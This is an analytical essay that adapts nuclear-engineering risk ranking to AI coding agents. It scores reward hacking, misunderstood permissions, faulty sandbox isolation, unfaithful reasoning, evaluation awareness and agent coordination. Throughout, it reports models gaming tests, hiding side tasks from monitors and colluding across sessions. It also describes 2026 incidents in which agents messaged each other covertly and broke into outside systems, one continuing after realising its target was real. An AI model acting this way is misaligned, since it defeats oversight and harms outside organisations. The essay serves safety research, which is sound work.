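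Researchers can also train a model to have a known flaw and check whether a safety method finds it, much as inspectors test an ultrasound probe on a pipe with a crack of known size. If the method finds the flaw in all of 20 independently made models, researchers can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of such cases, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. This is good evidence about flaws that researchers can plant. Flaws that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find, just as a machine-cut crack may reflect sound better than a natural one.

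### Can scaling laws replace physical scaling?

AI developers have found that as they use more computing power to train larger models on more data, the models' average error in predicting text falls along a fairly regular curve. A common form of this *scaling law* is

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b),

where L is the error, C is the amount of computing and L₀ is the error that would remain however much the developer used. Developers find L₀, a and b by fitting the curve to smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing reduces the removable part of the error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. A developer can use the curve to predict the error of an expensive model before training it, much as engineers use a small rig to predict what a reactor will do.

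Scaling laws for trained models are less like the scaling rules for physical systems than they appear. Engineers derive physical scaling rules from equations that hold at any size, so they know which ratios to keep the same and can calculate how a scaled-down test rig will differ from the full-size system, for example in the heat lost through its wall. A scaling law for trained models is a curve that has fitted past models. Nobody has similar equations for deciding which features of training have to stay the same, and a new training method could change the curve.

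A panel also needs to predict particular abilities, and the average error may be a poor guide to them. In a 20-step task, for example, a mistake in any step might ruin the result. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes such a task about 1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see almost no successes and then a steep rise. Someone who measured each step could have predicted the rise, but for many dangerous abilities nobody knows all the steps.

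It is even harder to predict what a model will tend to do with its abilities. A more capable coding agent may be better at finding ways to game its tests, and also better at understanding that its designers don't want it to. We can't tell from its average error in predicting text which effect will be stronger. Measuring the behaviour in smaller models may not help either. If they never rewrite the tests because they can't find the files, a curve fitted to their results would predict that larger models won't rewrite them either.

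Developers can test a scaling law for a particular behaviour by fitting the curve to all but their largest model, then predicting that model's result before measuring it. If the predictions were accurate for several generations in a row, a panel would have good reason to raise the knowledge score for that behaviour in slightly larger models. It would have much less reason to do so for far larger models or for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli found little reason to trust a statistical model at very low failure rates just because it works at higher ones.

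For now, scaling laws are probably most useful for estimating when models will gain an ability that a mechanism depends on, though even that problem isn't solved.

### Does established safety engineering carry over?

The two reports for ONR contain arguments for both answers. In the UK nuclear industry, a company has to justify safety software by showing that it followed good practice at every stage of development and by having the finished system independently and thoroughly assessed. Adelard finds that AI weakens both kinds of justification. Good practice in AI development is still changing quickly, and following it may not prevent or remove errors, because engineers can't trace a design decision through training to the model's behaviour. Independent assessors can still check the code that runs the model, for example by proving that it won't crash, but this doesn't show whether the model's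 answers are right. Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently be as reliable as conventional software.

Even so, Adelard expects much of existing practice to remain useful. Engineers can track versions of training data and models much as they do for software. They can still analyse how the whole system, including the people who operate it, might fail. If they assume the AI will sometimes be wrong, they can try to design the rest of the system so that the AI's errors do no harm.

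UK law also requires companies to reduce risk only as low as reasonably practicable, not to zero. Adelard argues that some uses of AI could meet this test if they remove more risk than they add and the remaining risk is tolerable. Littlewood and Strigini similarly said in 1993 that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce risk, because human surgeons make mistakes too.

A simple guard around the AI can make the whole system much safer. Suppose a model makes one dangerous request in every 100, and a short program blocks dangerous requests. Engineers have checked this program so carefully that they are 99% sure it is perfect. Even if a flawed guard would let every dangerous request through, the chance that any given request is dangerous and gets through is at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. This calculation doesn't assume that the model and the guard fail independently,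 but it does assume that the engineers can define "dangerous" well enough for a short program to recognise it. If they are wrong about the guard, all the dangerous requests could get through.

The route map ranks AI systems by the harm a failure could do and by whether anyone would notice it.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failures** | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
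| **Undetectable failures** | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |

Likelihood is normally half of a risk assessment, but Adelard left frequency out of this table because the frequency of AI failures may be hard to determine, especially for inputs unlike those in the training data. A panel on AI can sensibly consider detectability when it scores importance, since reward hacking, for example, matters less when a programmer catches most of the gamed repairs. But detectability can't fully replace frequency, because a failure that nobody would notice might happen every day or never.

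This approach suits systems with a narrow job and a safe state to fall back on. A face-recognition system at a gate, for instance, can refuse entry when it is unsure. The approach suits a general-purpose agent that can write to anyone, run programs and spend money less well, because engineers can't easily define every dangerous action or name a state that is always safe. Human supervision doesn't necessarily solve this. Adelard warns that a supervisor helps only if they can tell when to step in and have time to reach a safe state, and that people who come to trust a system may stop checking it.

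Established methods therefore seem to carry over to AI best when they organise people's judgement, and worst when they require a failure rate for the AI itself. A PIRT mostly organises judgement, but it also requires a reasonably complete list of mechanisms, and even the nuclear industry is at an early stage of producing one for AI. Adelard places the UK nuclear industry early in the first of three phases on its route map. It recommends a theoretical hazard analysis and a set of typical causes of AI failure as part of the work on the lowest-risk systems, and advises working on systems with limited control before fully autonomous ones.

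## What would such a table look like for an AI agent?

An AI developer could draw up a table of mechanisms for one of its own agents now, although much of the evidence is thin. This example covers an agent that does long coding and research tasks for the company that built it. The scores illustrate the method and are not the findings of any panel. Someone else could reasonably score the same evidence differently.

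The agent works for hours at a time and can run programs, edit files and connect to other computers. The figure of merit is the number of tasks per 1,000 in which the agent takes at least one unauthorised action on an outside system. "Outside" means beyond the environment the developer set up for the task, so the company's own live servers count. An action is unauthorised if the people responsible for the system haven't permitted it. The figure counts tasks rather than actions because otherwise one agent that sent 10,000 requests to a server would dominate the total. The evidence stops at the end of 2025, so readers can compare the scores with what happened later.

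### Where each mechanism enters

The scenario has three phases. In training, the agent practises on tasks that a program scores. In testing, the developer measures what the agent can do and how safely it behaves. The agent should have no route to outside systems during training or testing. In internal use, employees give it real work, which requires access to real systems.

Koessler and Schuett recommend drawing a "bow tie" to analyse a risk. The unwanted event goes in the middle, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and controls in between. For an AI agent, reward hacking and misunderstanding are causes. Faulty isolation and misleading written reasoning weaken the controls. Evaluation awareness mainly distorts the developer's estimate of how often the causes occur, and coordination among agents mainly makes the consequences worse.

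A rough formula for the figure of merit is

F = 1,000 × q × (h + m) × (1 − c),

where q is the share of tasks in which the agent can reach an outside system. Among those tasks, h is the share in which it acts without permission to get a better score, and m is the share in which it wrongly treats an action as permitted. A monitor, which is a program that reads the agent's reasoning and actions, blocks a share c of the attempts. All the values below are invented, because the published evidence is much less specific.

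| | Training | Testing | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can reach outside systems (q) | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| Acts without permission for a better score (h) | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Wrongly treats an action as permitted (m) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Attempts that the monitor blocks (c) | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| **Unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks (F)** | **0.24** | **0.48** | **2.0** |

A mechanism's importance is high if removing it would change F by more than 50%, medium if by 10 to 50%, and low if by less than 10%. The state of knowledge is good if someone could predict the mechanism's effect on F for the developer's next model to within a factor of two, and partial if to within a factor of ten. It is poor if the prediction would be less accurate, or if nobody knows whether the mechanism raises or lowers F. Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to document their reasoning, so each score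 below includes a reason.

The changes can add up to more than 100%. For example, an unauthorised action in testing needs both a gap in the isolation and an attempt to use it, so removing either would prevent the action.

### Reward hacking

Most reward hacking doesn't touch an outside system. An agent that rewrites its own test files cheats without leaving its environment. Reward hacking adds to the figure of merit when the easiest way to get a high score is to go outside that environment, for example by fetching the answers from another server.

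METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) has some of the clearest figures on cheating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave an early version of OpenAI's model o3 two sets of tasks. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set that includes many software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also be harder.

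METR probably missed some cases of cheating. It checked two detection methods on an older model's runs. Looking for suspiciously high scores found three real cases, and having another AI model read the runs found four. Both methods found two of the same cases, so they found five in all. If the methods were independent, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so both missed about one. But some cheating is probably hard to spot by either method, in which case the true total would be higher.

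Newer models seem to cheat less. On one set of coding problems in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5, the earlier Opus 4.1 cheated 14% of the time and Opus 4.5 never did. But Anthropic picked these problems because earlier models, including Opus 4.1, often cheated on them, which makes any later model look better by comparison. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in coding, also found a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that newer models now cheat on harder tasks instead.

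In the formula, removing reward hacking would cut F by 83% in training and testing, but by only 25% in internal use, where a program rarely scores the work. Reward hacking is therefore of high importance in training and testing, and of medium importance in internal use. The state of knowledge is partial. Researchers have measured cheating many times, but the rate for a single model varied 43-fold between sets of tasks, and these studies didn't measure how often the cheating extended to outside systems.

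To measure that, the developer could put answers on a second server that it owns, tell the agent not to use that server, and run the same tasks with and without the scoring program that makes the answers useful. If removing the scoring program cut the rate of unauthorised access from 2% to 1%, the developer would need about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

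### Misunderstanding what is authorised

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend, from mistakes, where it doesn't know that its actions will cause harm. Reward hacking and misunderstanding differ in a similar way here. Suppose an employee asks the agent to fix a program that keeps crashing. The employee wants a correction to review, but the agent has the password to the live server and changes the program there directly. No score was involved, and the agent may have had good reason to think the employee wanted this.

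It is hard to tell from actions alone whether an agent misunderstood the user's intentions or knowingly went against them. After o3 had cheated, METR asked it whether its actions fitted the user's intentions. On some tasks it reliably answered yes, which is consistent with a misunderstanding, but on one task it answered no 10 times out of 10.

Another clue is whether clearer instructions help. Anthropic gave its models coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly and counted how often they cheated instead of giving up. It then repeated the test, explicitly telling the models to report unreasonable problems and not to cheat.

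| Model | Cheating without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% | 36% |

The reduction is not a reliable measure of how much of the cheating was due to misunderstanding. The instruction also offered an acceptable alternative to cheating, which a model that already understood might have taken. A model can also ignore an instruction that it understands. When METR told o3 not to cheat on one task, with 20 runs for each wording, the instruction made almost no difference to how often it cheated.

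The best evidence on ordinary work is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its report on the model's abilities and safety. While employees used early versions of the model for programming, an automatic monitor checked about 10% of its actions. Very rarely, the model did something security-sensitive, such as updating an internal system without being explicitly asked to. In the cases Anthropic caught, the model didn't try to hide what it had done. Anthropic doesn't give a rate, so "very rarely" could mean one task in a thousand or one in a million.

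Misunderstanding accounts for 17% of F in training and testing and 75% in internal use, so its importance is medium in the first two and high in the third. The high rating depends heavily on the invented value of m. The state of knowledge is poor because nobody can estimate m to within a factor of ten from these results.

A useful study would give the agent the same jobs with its permissions stated clearly, vaguely or not at all. Before each job, the agent would list the systems it thinks it is allowed to use. If it then uses a system that isn't on its list, it probably didn't misunderstand its permissions. If the list is wrong, the developer can see which wording caused the error.

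### Faulty isolation of test environments

Developers usually run training and tests in isolated environments so that the agent's actions can't affect anyone else. If someone sets up an environment wrongly, an action that should have been harmless can reach a real computer, and the agent may not know that it has left the environment.

The closest evidence from METR concerns a different boundary, between an agent's work and the software that scores it. METR had tested its tasks on people and AI agents to make cheating hard, but o3 still found ways to do it. In one case, it located the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. This shows that careful designers can miss gaps that an agent later finds, but not how often an environment is open to an outside network.

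Perfect isolation would reduce F to zero in training and testing, so faulty isolation has high importance in both. Faulty isolation doesn't apply to internal use, where the developer deliberately gives the agent access. The state of knowledge is poor because the evidence gives no estimate of q.

This is probably the cheapest gap to fill, because the study doesn't need an AI model. Engineers could pick environments at random, run an ordinary program inside each and check whether it can contact a computer outside. If the program failed in all of 300 environments, they could be 95% confident that it would succeed in fewer than 1% of the company's environments. They would need to repeat the check whenever the company changed how it builds them.

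### Written reasoning that doesn't reflect the real reasoning

If the agent's written reasoning leaves out the real reason for an action, the monitor has less evidence and will stop fewer unauthorised actions. In this scenario, only internal use has a monitor that blocks actions, so the mechanism has little effect elsewhere.

The 2025 evidence is fairly encouraging. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes tests in which models could use clues to reach an answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to notice that it had done so. In a separate pilot, OpenAI ran METR's reward-hacking detector on part of a set of 2,752 past queries to o3 and sent back the 15 most suspicious results and 10 random ones. METR's reviewers confirmed that the detector correctly identified reasoning about cheating.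 But ten random results are too few to show how much the detector missed. Even if all ten had been clean, up to about 26% of the unflagged reasoning could still have involved cheating.

Anthropic reports some exceptions. On about 1% of the science and mathematics questions in part of Opus 4.5's training, the model's reasoning was unfaithful or deceptive. Typically, it settled on one answer in its reasoning and then gave another, probably because it recognised the question. Anthropic also tested whether the model could carry out a harmful side task without being noticed by a monitor that could read its reasoning. It succeeded in 7.7% of attempts. This test measures whether the model can hide something when told to, so it gives little evidence of how often the model would do so unprompted.

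METR's reassuring result is also limited to behaviour complicated enough to require written reasoning, whereas an unauthorised action may be a single command. Anthropic said in its report on Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful, because its best earlier tests relied on misbehaviour that newer models rarely showed.

If fully faithful reasoning raised the share of attempts that the monitor blocks from 50% to 60%, F in internal use would fall by 20%, from 2.0 to 1.6. Importance is therefore medium in that phase, and it is low in the others. The state of knowledge is partial. In the most useful study, researchers would plant the cause of unauthorised actions, so that they know what it is, and measure how detection changes with the number of steps the action requires.

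### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness can affect F in two ways. If the agent behaves better in tests than at work, the developer will underestimate h and m and may leave weak safeguards in place. The agent might also mistake a real system for part of a test and act on it because nothing seems to be at stake.

In 2025, models began to say much more often that they suspected they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being in a test in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that looks for deception in AI systems, found unambiguous comments in 58% of its own tests of Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. But these comments are an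 imperfect measure of awareness. Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models when the institute asked it directly whether a situation was a test.

Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behaviour by suppressing, one at a time, patterns in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that seemed to represent things like fiction or testing. It used 100 made-up scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without suppression, the model called the scenario a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. With the most effective pattern suppressed, it took a misaligned action in 8 to 9% of the scenarios. Suppressing ten random patterns had no such effect, which suggests that the misaligned actions weren't simply the result of disturbing the model.

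The 8 to 9% figure is the highest from fourteen patterns, and most of the others gave 5% or less, so luck may have inflated it. But the suppression was probably incomplete, so the full effect could be larger. The effect also varied between tests. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios, so awareness is unlikely to explain all of the newer model's improvement.

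Anthropic then removed training material that it thought had made the problem worse. The UK institute found that an early version of Opus 4.5 commented on testing about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 (12.7% compared with 26.5%) when neither model reasoned in writing first. Anthropic reported that awareness then rose again during training and ended near Sonnet 4.5's level. Suppressing this awareness in Opus 4.5 increased misbehaviour only slightly, and suppressing random patterns produced some of the same increase.

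Other models can react in the opposite way. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, used a similar technique on three openly available models. When harmful requests mentioned obviously fictional websites, making the models more aware of testing made them carry out more of the requests. When the details were realistic, the effect varied by model. Making one model less aware of testing doubled the share of harmful tasks it carried out.

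Awareness of being tested also seems to grow with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that internal signs of this awareness grew stronger along a fairly regular curve in four families of models. The curve may help predict how well a larger model will recognise tests, but not how it will behave when it recognises one.

Importance is medium in all three phases. In training and testing, removing awareness might raise h from 2% to 2.5%, which would increase F by about a fifth. In internal use, more realistic tests might lead the developer to fix problems that cause a fifth of the unauthorised actions. Both figures are guesses. The state of knowledge is poor because even the direction of the effect differs between models.

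The best study would compare how an agent does the same job in a test and in real use. The UK institute has software that generates coding sessions for tests, and models had difficulty distinguishing these from real sessions when the tasks were harmless. A developer could build tests from records of completed internal jobs and compare how often the agent exceeded its authority in each setting. This would be expensive because unauthorised actions are rare, so somebody would have to review many real sessions.

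### Coordination among agents

Agents can coordinate by sending each other messages, leaving files in a shared folder or behaving alike. An agent that finds a gap in its environment could tell the others, so a single discovery might lead to many unauthorised actions. Agents might also divide a job so that no single step looks suspicious to a monitor.

There is little direct evidence from 2025. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario meant to involve collusion between AI agents. The model noticed that the set-up looked unrealistic and partly refused, so the result is weak evidence about collusion.

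Copies of one model might also act together without communicating. Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to produce a forbidden word in at least one of many separate sessions, but never in the 10% that counted as tests. Without written reasoning, it could do this only with a trivially small number of sessions. When it could reason in unmonitored text, it succeeded 63.3% of the time with 1,000 sessions, close to the maximum of about 70% for copies that act independently. Anthropic calls this a toy test and considers such private reasoning unrealistic for current models.

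Shah and colleagues treat harm from interactions among several agents mainly as a structural risk, one that changing a single system wouldn't have prevented, and leave it out of their technical plan. That limit is reasonable for a paper, but a developer that runs hundreds of agents on one network needs to include their interactions.

The importance score is low in every phase because the scenario assumes that most tasks involve one agent and that messages between agents cause only about 2% of unauthorised actions. The state of knowledge is poor. To improve it, the developer could run the same tasks with 1, 10 and 100 agents in a sealed environment, with and without a shared message board, and see whether attempts at unauthorised actions per agent rise.

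### The order of research questions

The rankings below follow the Japanese inspection panel's order for combinations of importance and knowledge, using each mechanism's highest importance score. They omit the panel's rule of moving uncertain topics down a level because that rule doesn't suit dangerous mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Importance: training / testing / internal use | Knowledge | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
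| Faulty isolation | High / high / does not apply | Poor | 1 |
| Misunderstanding | Medium / medium / high | Poor | 1 |
| Reward hacking | High / high / medium | Partial | 2 |
| Evaluation awareness | Medium / medium / medium | Poor | 2 |
| Misleading written reasoning | Low / low / medium | Partial | 3 |
| Coordination | Low / low / low | Poor | 4 |

If the cheaper study goes first when two mechanisms share a place, the research questions come in this order:

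1. How many training and test environments can reach an outside system?
2. How often does the agent misjudge what it may do in ordinary work?
3. How often does reward hacking lead the agent to an outside system?
4. Does the agent behave differently in a test and in the same job at work?
5. How much does a monitor miss when an unauthorised action needs little reasoning?
6. Do agents make more unauthorised attempts when they can communicate?

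Reward hacking has the most direct measurements of the six but comes third, because the first two questions concern large effects that we know even less about. The first question is closer to an engineering check than to research. If a developer found and closed every gap, the third question would be much less urgent in training and testing, so it makes sense to do the cheap check before paying for thousands of runs.

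### If the worst event is what matters

The order changes if the ranking is based on the cost of repairing the damage from the worst single event in a year. Suppose misunderstandings cause 75 incidents costing up to $10,000 each, and one incident involving many agents costs $5 million. Preventing all the misunderstandings would remove nearly every incident without changing the worst one.

| Mechanism | Importance: rate → worst event | Knowledge: rate → worst event | Place: rate → worst event |
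|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Low → high | Poor → poor | 4 → 1 |
| Misleading written reasoning | Medium → high | Partial → poor | 3 → 1 |
| Evaluation awareness | Medium → high | Poor → poor | 2 → 1 |
| Faulty isolation | High → high | Poor → poor | 1 → 1 |
| Misunderstanding | High → medium | Poor → poor | 1 → 2 |
| Reward hacking | High → medium | Partial → poor | 2 → 2 |

Coordination moves up the most because many agents can do more damage than one before anybody reacts. Misleading reasoning moves up because it can delay that reaction. Evaluation awareness also moves up because developers can study the most serious situations only in artificial tests, which are often the easiest to recognise. Faulty isolation stays high because one mistake in a template can open every environment the company builds from it.

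Misunderstanding falls to medium. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well against mistakes. Mistakes can still do serious damage, though. In one of their examples, an AI agent running a power grid causes a power cut by overloading a line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. Reward hacking also falls to medium, because METR described the cheating it had seen as relatively benign and easy to detect. But o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs on a task after being told that the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, so models may cheat even when the stakes are high.

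Knowledge is poor throughout, because nearly all the evidence is about how often something happens, with little on how bad it could get. Four mechanisms tie for first place on the two scores. To choose between them, the developer would have to consider the cost of each study and the decisions it could change.

### Where two reasonable scorers would differ

Two scorers could disagree about the **border between reward hacking and misunderstanding**. Suppose the second scorer thinks most unauthorised actions in internal use are attempts to make a task look finished, and counts these as reward hacking. Swapping the two invented shares for internal use, so that h is 0.3% and m is 0.1%, leaves F at 2.0. But reward hacking is now highly important in all three phases, while misunderstanding drops to medium importance in all three and falls from first place to second. The experiment in which the agent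 lists its permissions would help to settle the disagreement.

They could also disagree about **how to combine the phases**. The table uses the highest score from any phase, but another scorer might pool all the tasks. If the company runs 1 million training tasks, 10,000 tests and 50,000 internal tasks a year, the formula gives about 345 unauthorised actions, 240 of them in training. Misunderstanding causes about 116 of the 345, or 34%, so its importance is only medium when the tasks are pooled. Pooling is reasonable if every action does similar harm, but it can hide a problem in a phase with fewer tasks.

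An engineer could give **faulty isolation** a good knowledge score because people have known how to separate computer networks for decades. Its score in this table is poor because nobody can predict how often a particular company gets isolation wrong. Someone who agreed with the engineer would fund better engineering, while someone who agreed with the table's score would start by measuring how often isolation fails, although the first step is much the same in practice.

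The importance score for **evaluation awareness** depends on what scorers count. Someone who counts only the actions it directly causes might rate its importance low, while someone who also counts every problem the developer failed to fix because the tests looked reassuring might rate it high. The medium score lies between these views, but a real panel should choose a definition before it votes.

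## How should the scores change as evidence arrives?

The table for the AI agent used evidence up to the end of 2025. Later evidence can raise or lower either score independently. Suppose the company with the coding agent has rated reward hacking as highly important and poorly understood. It then runs 1,000 jobs with and without locked test files, and finds that gaming the tests causes hardly any faulty repairs. This result lowers the importance score and raises the knowledge score.

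A surprise can also lower the knowledge score. Suppose engineers believe that the agent games tests only by editing the test files, so they lock the files and rate their knowledge as good. A month later they discover that the agent has been copying the expected answers from an old log. They now know more facts about reward hacking, but their knowledge score should fall. It measures how well they can predict the effect, and their wrong explanation had made the old score too high.

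### How nuclear engineers revise a table

*Study of a methodology of identifying important research problems* describes PIRT as an iterative process with "significant feedback" between its parts, so a panel can change its ranks after a sensitivity study. A sensitivity study mainly affects importance scores, while an experiment mainly affects knowledge scores. If an experiment contradicts the simulation the panel used to judge importance, both scores may need to change.

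Published tables that give a phenomenon's rank both before and after an experiment are hard to find. Years of research don't necessarily raise a knowledge score. Williams, Wachs and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessment of swelling and constituent redistribution in uranium-zirconium fuel* that, after more than 30 years of study, engineers still lacked models that could predict how this fuel behaves. Their ranking tables supported a study to separate the effects of temperature, fission rate and alloy composition.

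The closest documented case of a score changing with evidence involves a simulation rather than a phenomenon. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, Lin and Dinh (2020) asked whether a program could predict the force of flood water on the building housing a nuclear plant's emergency generators. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of linked claims in which each claim's probability depends on the claims that feed into it.

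Lin and Dinh first judge whether an experiment's data apply to the real flood. They ask whether the physics is the same (relevance), whether the experiment covers the right range of conditions (scaling) and whether the measurements are precise enough (uncertainty). If all three answers are yes, they set the probability that the data apply at 100%. They lower it to 60% if only the precision is inadequate, to 20% if only the scaling is inadequate, and to 5% if both are. If the physics is different, the probability is zero.

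They then consider how well the program matched the data. A good match to data that apply gives a 100% belief that the program is adequate. A good match to data that don't apply gives 25%. If the only problem is scaling, a good match therefore gives

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%.

Lin and Dinh combined evidence from two experiments. In one, water from a breaking dam hit a fixed object, and the result alone gave a belief of 100%. In the other, a solid object moved in water. That experiment was too small to represent a real flood, and it gave a belief of 36%. Their formula gave the dam experiment about 73% of the weight, mostly because its conditions were closer to those of a real flood. The combined belief was therefore 0.73 × 100% + 0.27 × 36%, or 83%. When they assumed an even chance that the scaling was adequate, the belief fell to 71%.

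These figures are uncertain. Lin and Dinh say they assigned many of the probabilities arbitrarily, and when they varied the dam experiment's weight from 44% to 100%, the final belief ranged from 64% to 100%. Their formula also rates the dam data slightly higher for measurement quality than the other team's data, even though the dam data came from published graphs with no stated error and the other team repeated its measurements. The three questions are still useful for AI. A test of last year's model may be irrelevant to a new model that was trained differently, may not scale to it because the old model was less capable, or may be imprecise because it had only 20 trials.

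### Updating a failure rate

When the evidence is a count of failures, a panel can update its estimate with a *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b). This describes how likely each possible failure rate is, and a and b work like counts of failures and successes. Its mean is a/(a + b), and its standard deviation is

√(ab / ((a + b)² × (a + b + 1))).

Suppose a panel starts with Beta(1, 9), as if it had seen one failure and nine successes. Its estimate of the failure rate is 10%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The developer then runs 20 trials and sees 3 failures. The panel adds the 3 failures to the first number and the 17 successes to the second, which gives Beta(4, 26).

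Then the developer releases a new version of the model. The panel judges that four of the old trials are as informative as one trial of the new version, so it divides the old counts by four, giving 0.75 failures and 4.25 successes, and adds these to the starting numbers to get Beta(1.75, 13.25).

| | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that the true rate is within a factor of two of the mean |
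|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trials | Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 50% |
| After 3 failures in 20 trials | Beta(4, 26) | 0.13 | 0.06 | 85% |
| Same trials, counted at a quarter | Beta(1.75, 13.25) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 64% |

The new version cancels more than half of the gain in knowledge, although nobody has found a mistake in the trials. The mean also moves back towards the starting estimate. This shift is not evidence in the new version's favour, because nobody has tested it yet.

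The factor of a quarter and the decision to leave the starting estimate alone are both judgements. If that estimate also came from older models, the panel should discount it too. Dividing both numbers in Beta(4, 26) by four gives Beta(1, 6.5). The mean stays at 0.13 but the standard deviation rises to 0.12, so the panel is now less certain than it thought it was before the first trial. A few new trials would replace these guesses.

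New data usually narrow the distribution, but a surprise can widen it. If a panel starts with Beta(1, 99) and then sees 3 failures in 5 trials, the mean rises from 1% to 3.8% and the standard deviation from 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points. In that case the panel should also question the calculation. If the true rate were 1%, only about one set of five trials in 100,000 would contain exactly three failures. More likely, the trials differed from the cases the panel had in mind.

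### Why knowledge about AI systems expires

Evidence about an AI model loses value when its developer replaces the model, which happens every few months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model's system card says its "monitorability has decreased" compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A study of how well a monitor could follow Sol's reasoning may therefore overstate how well it can follow Astra's.

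Tests can also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently.

Evidence about safeguards also goes out of date, because agents become better at defeating them. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An isolated environment that contained last year's agents may not contain Astra, so it makes sense to record the model version, tools and date beside every knowledge score.

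### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

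OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

The explanation for the agents' behaviour changed as evidence came in. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had already discovered how to calculate the secret codes, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a code obtained that way. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. OpenAI's own technical report,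 published the same day, still describes agents looking for solutions online. Hiding the answers would help if agents are looking for them, but much less if they are trying to fool a scorer.

According to the technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the main model. In preliminary experiments after the incident, a model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products.

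OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of these runs, spread across three incidents, a model broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but misconfigured test environments gave them access.

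The three models involved in the incidents behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it wasn't. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

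### Rescoring the table

These scores use the same grades as before and the same figure of merit, the number of tasks per 1,000 that include an unauthorised action on an outside system. They are again one possible reading of the evidence. An arrow marks a change.

| Mechanism | Importance: training / testing / internal use | Knowledge | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Low → medium / low → high / low | Poor | 4 → 1 |
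| Reward hacking | High / high / medium | Partial → poor | 2 → 1 |
| Misunderstanding | Medium / medium → high / high | Poor | 1 |
| Faulty isolation: the agent breaks out | High / high / does not apply | Poor | 1 |
| Faulty isolation: someone leaves it open | High / high / does not apply | Poor → partial | 1 → 2 |
| Evaluation awareness | Medium / medium / medium | Poor | 2 |
| Misleading written reasoning | Low / low / medium | Partial → poor | 3 → 2 |
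| Tampering with records (new) | Low / low / low | Poor | 4 |

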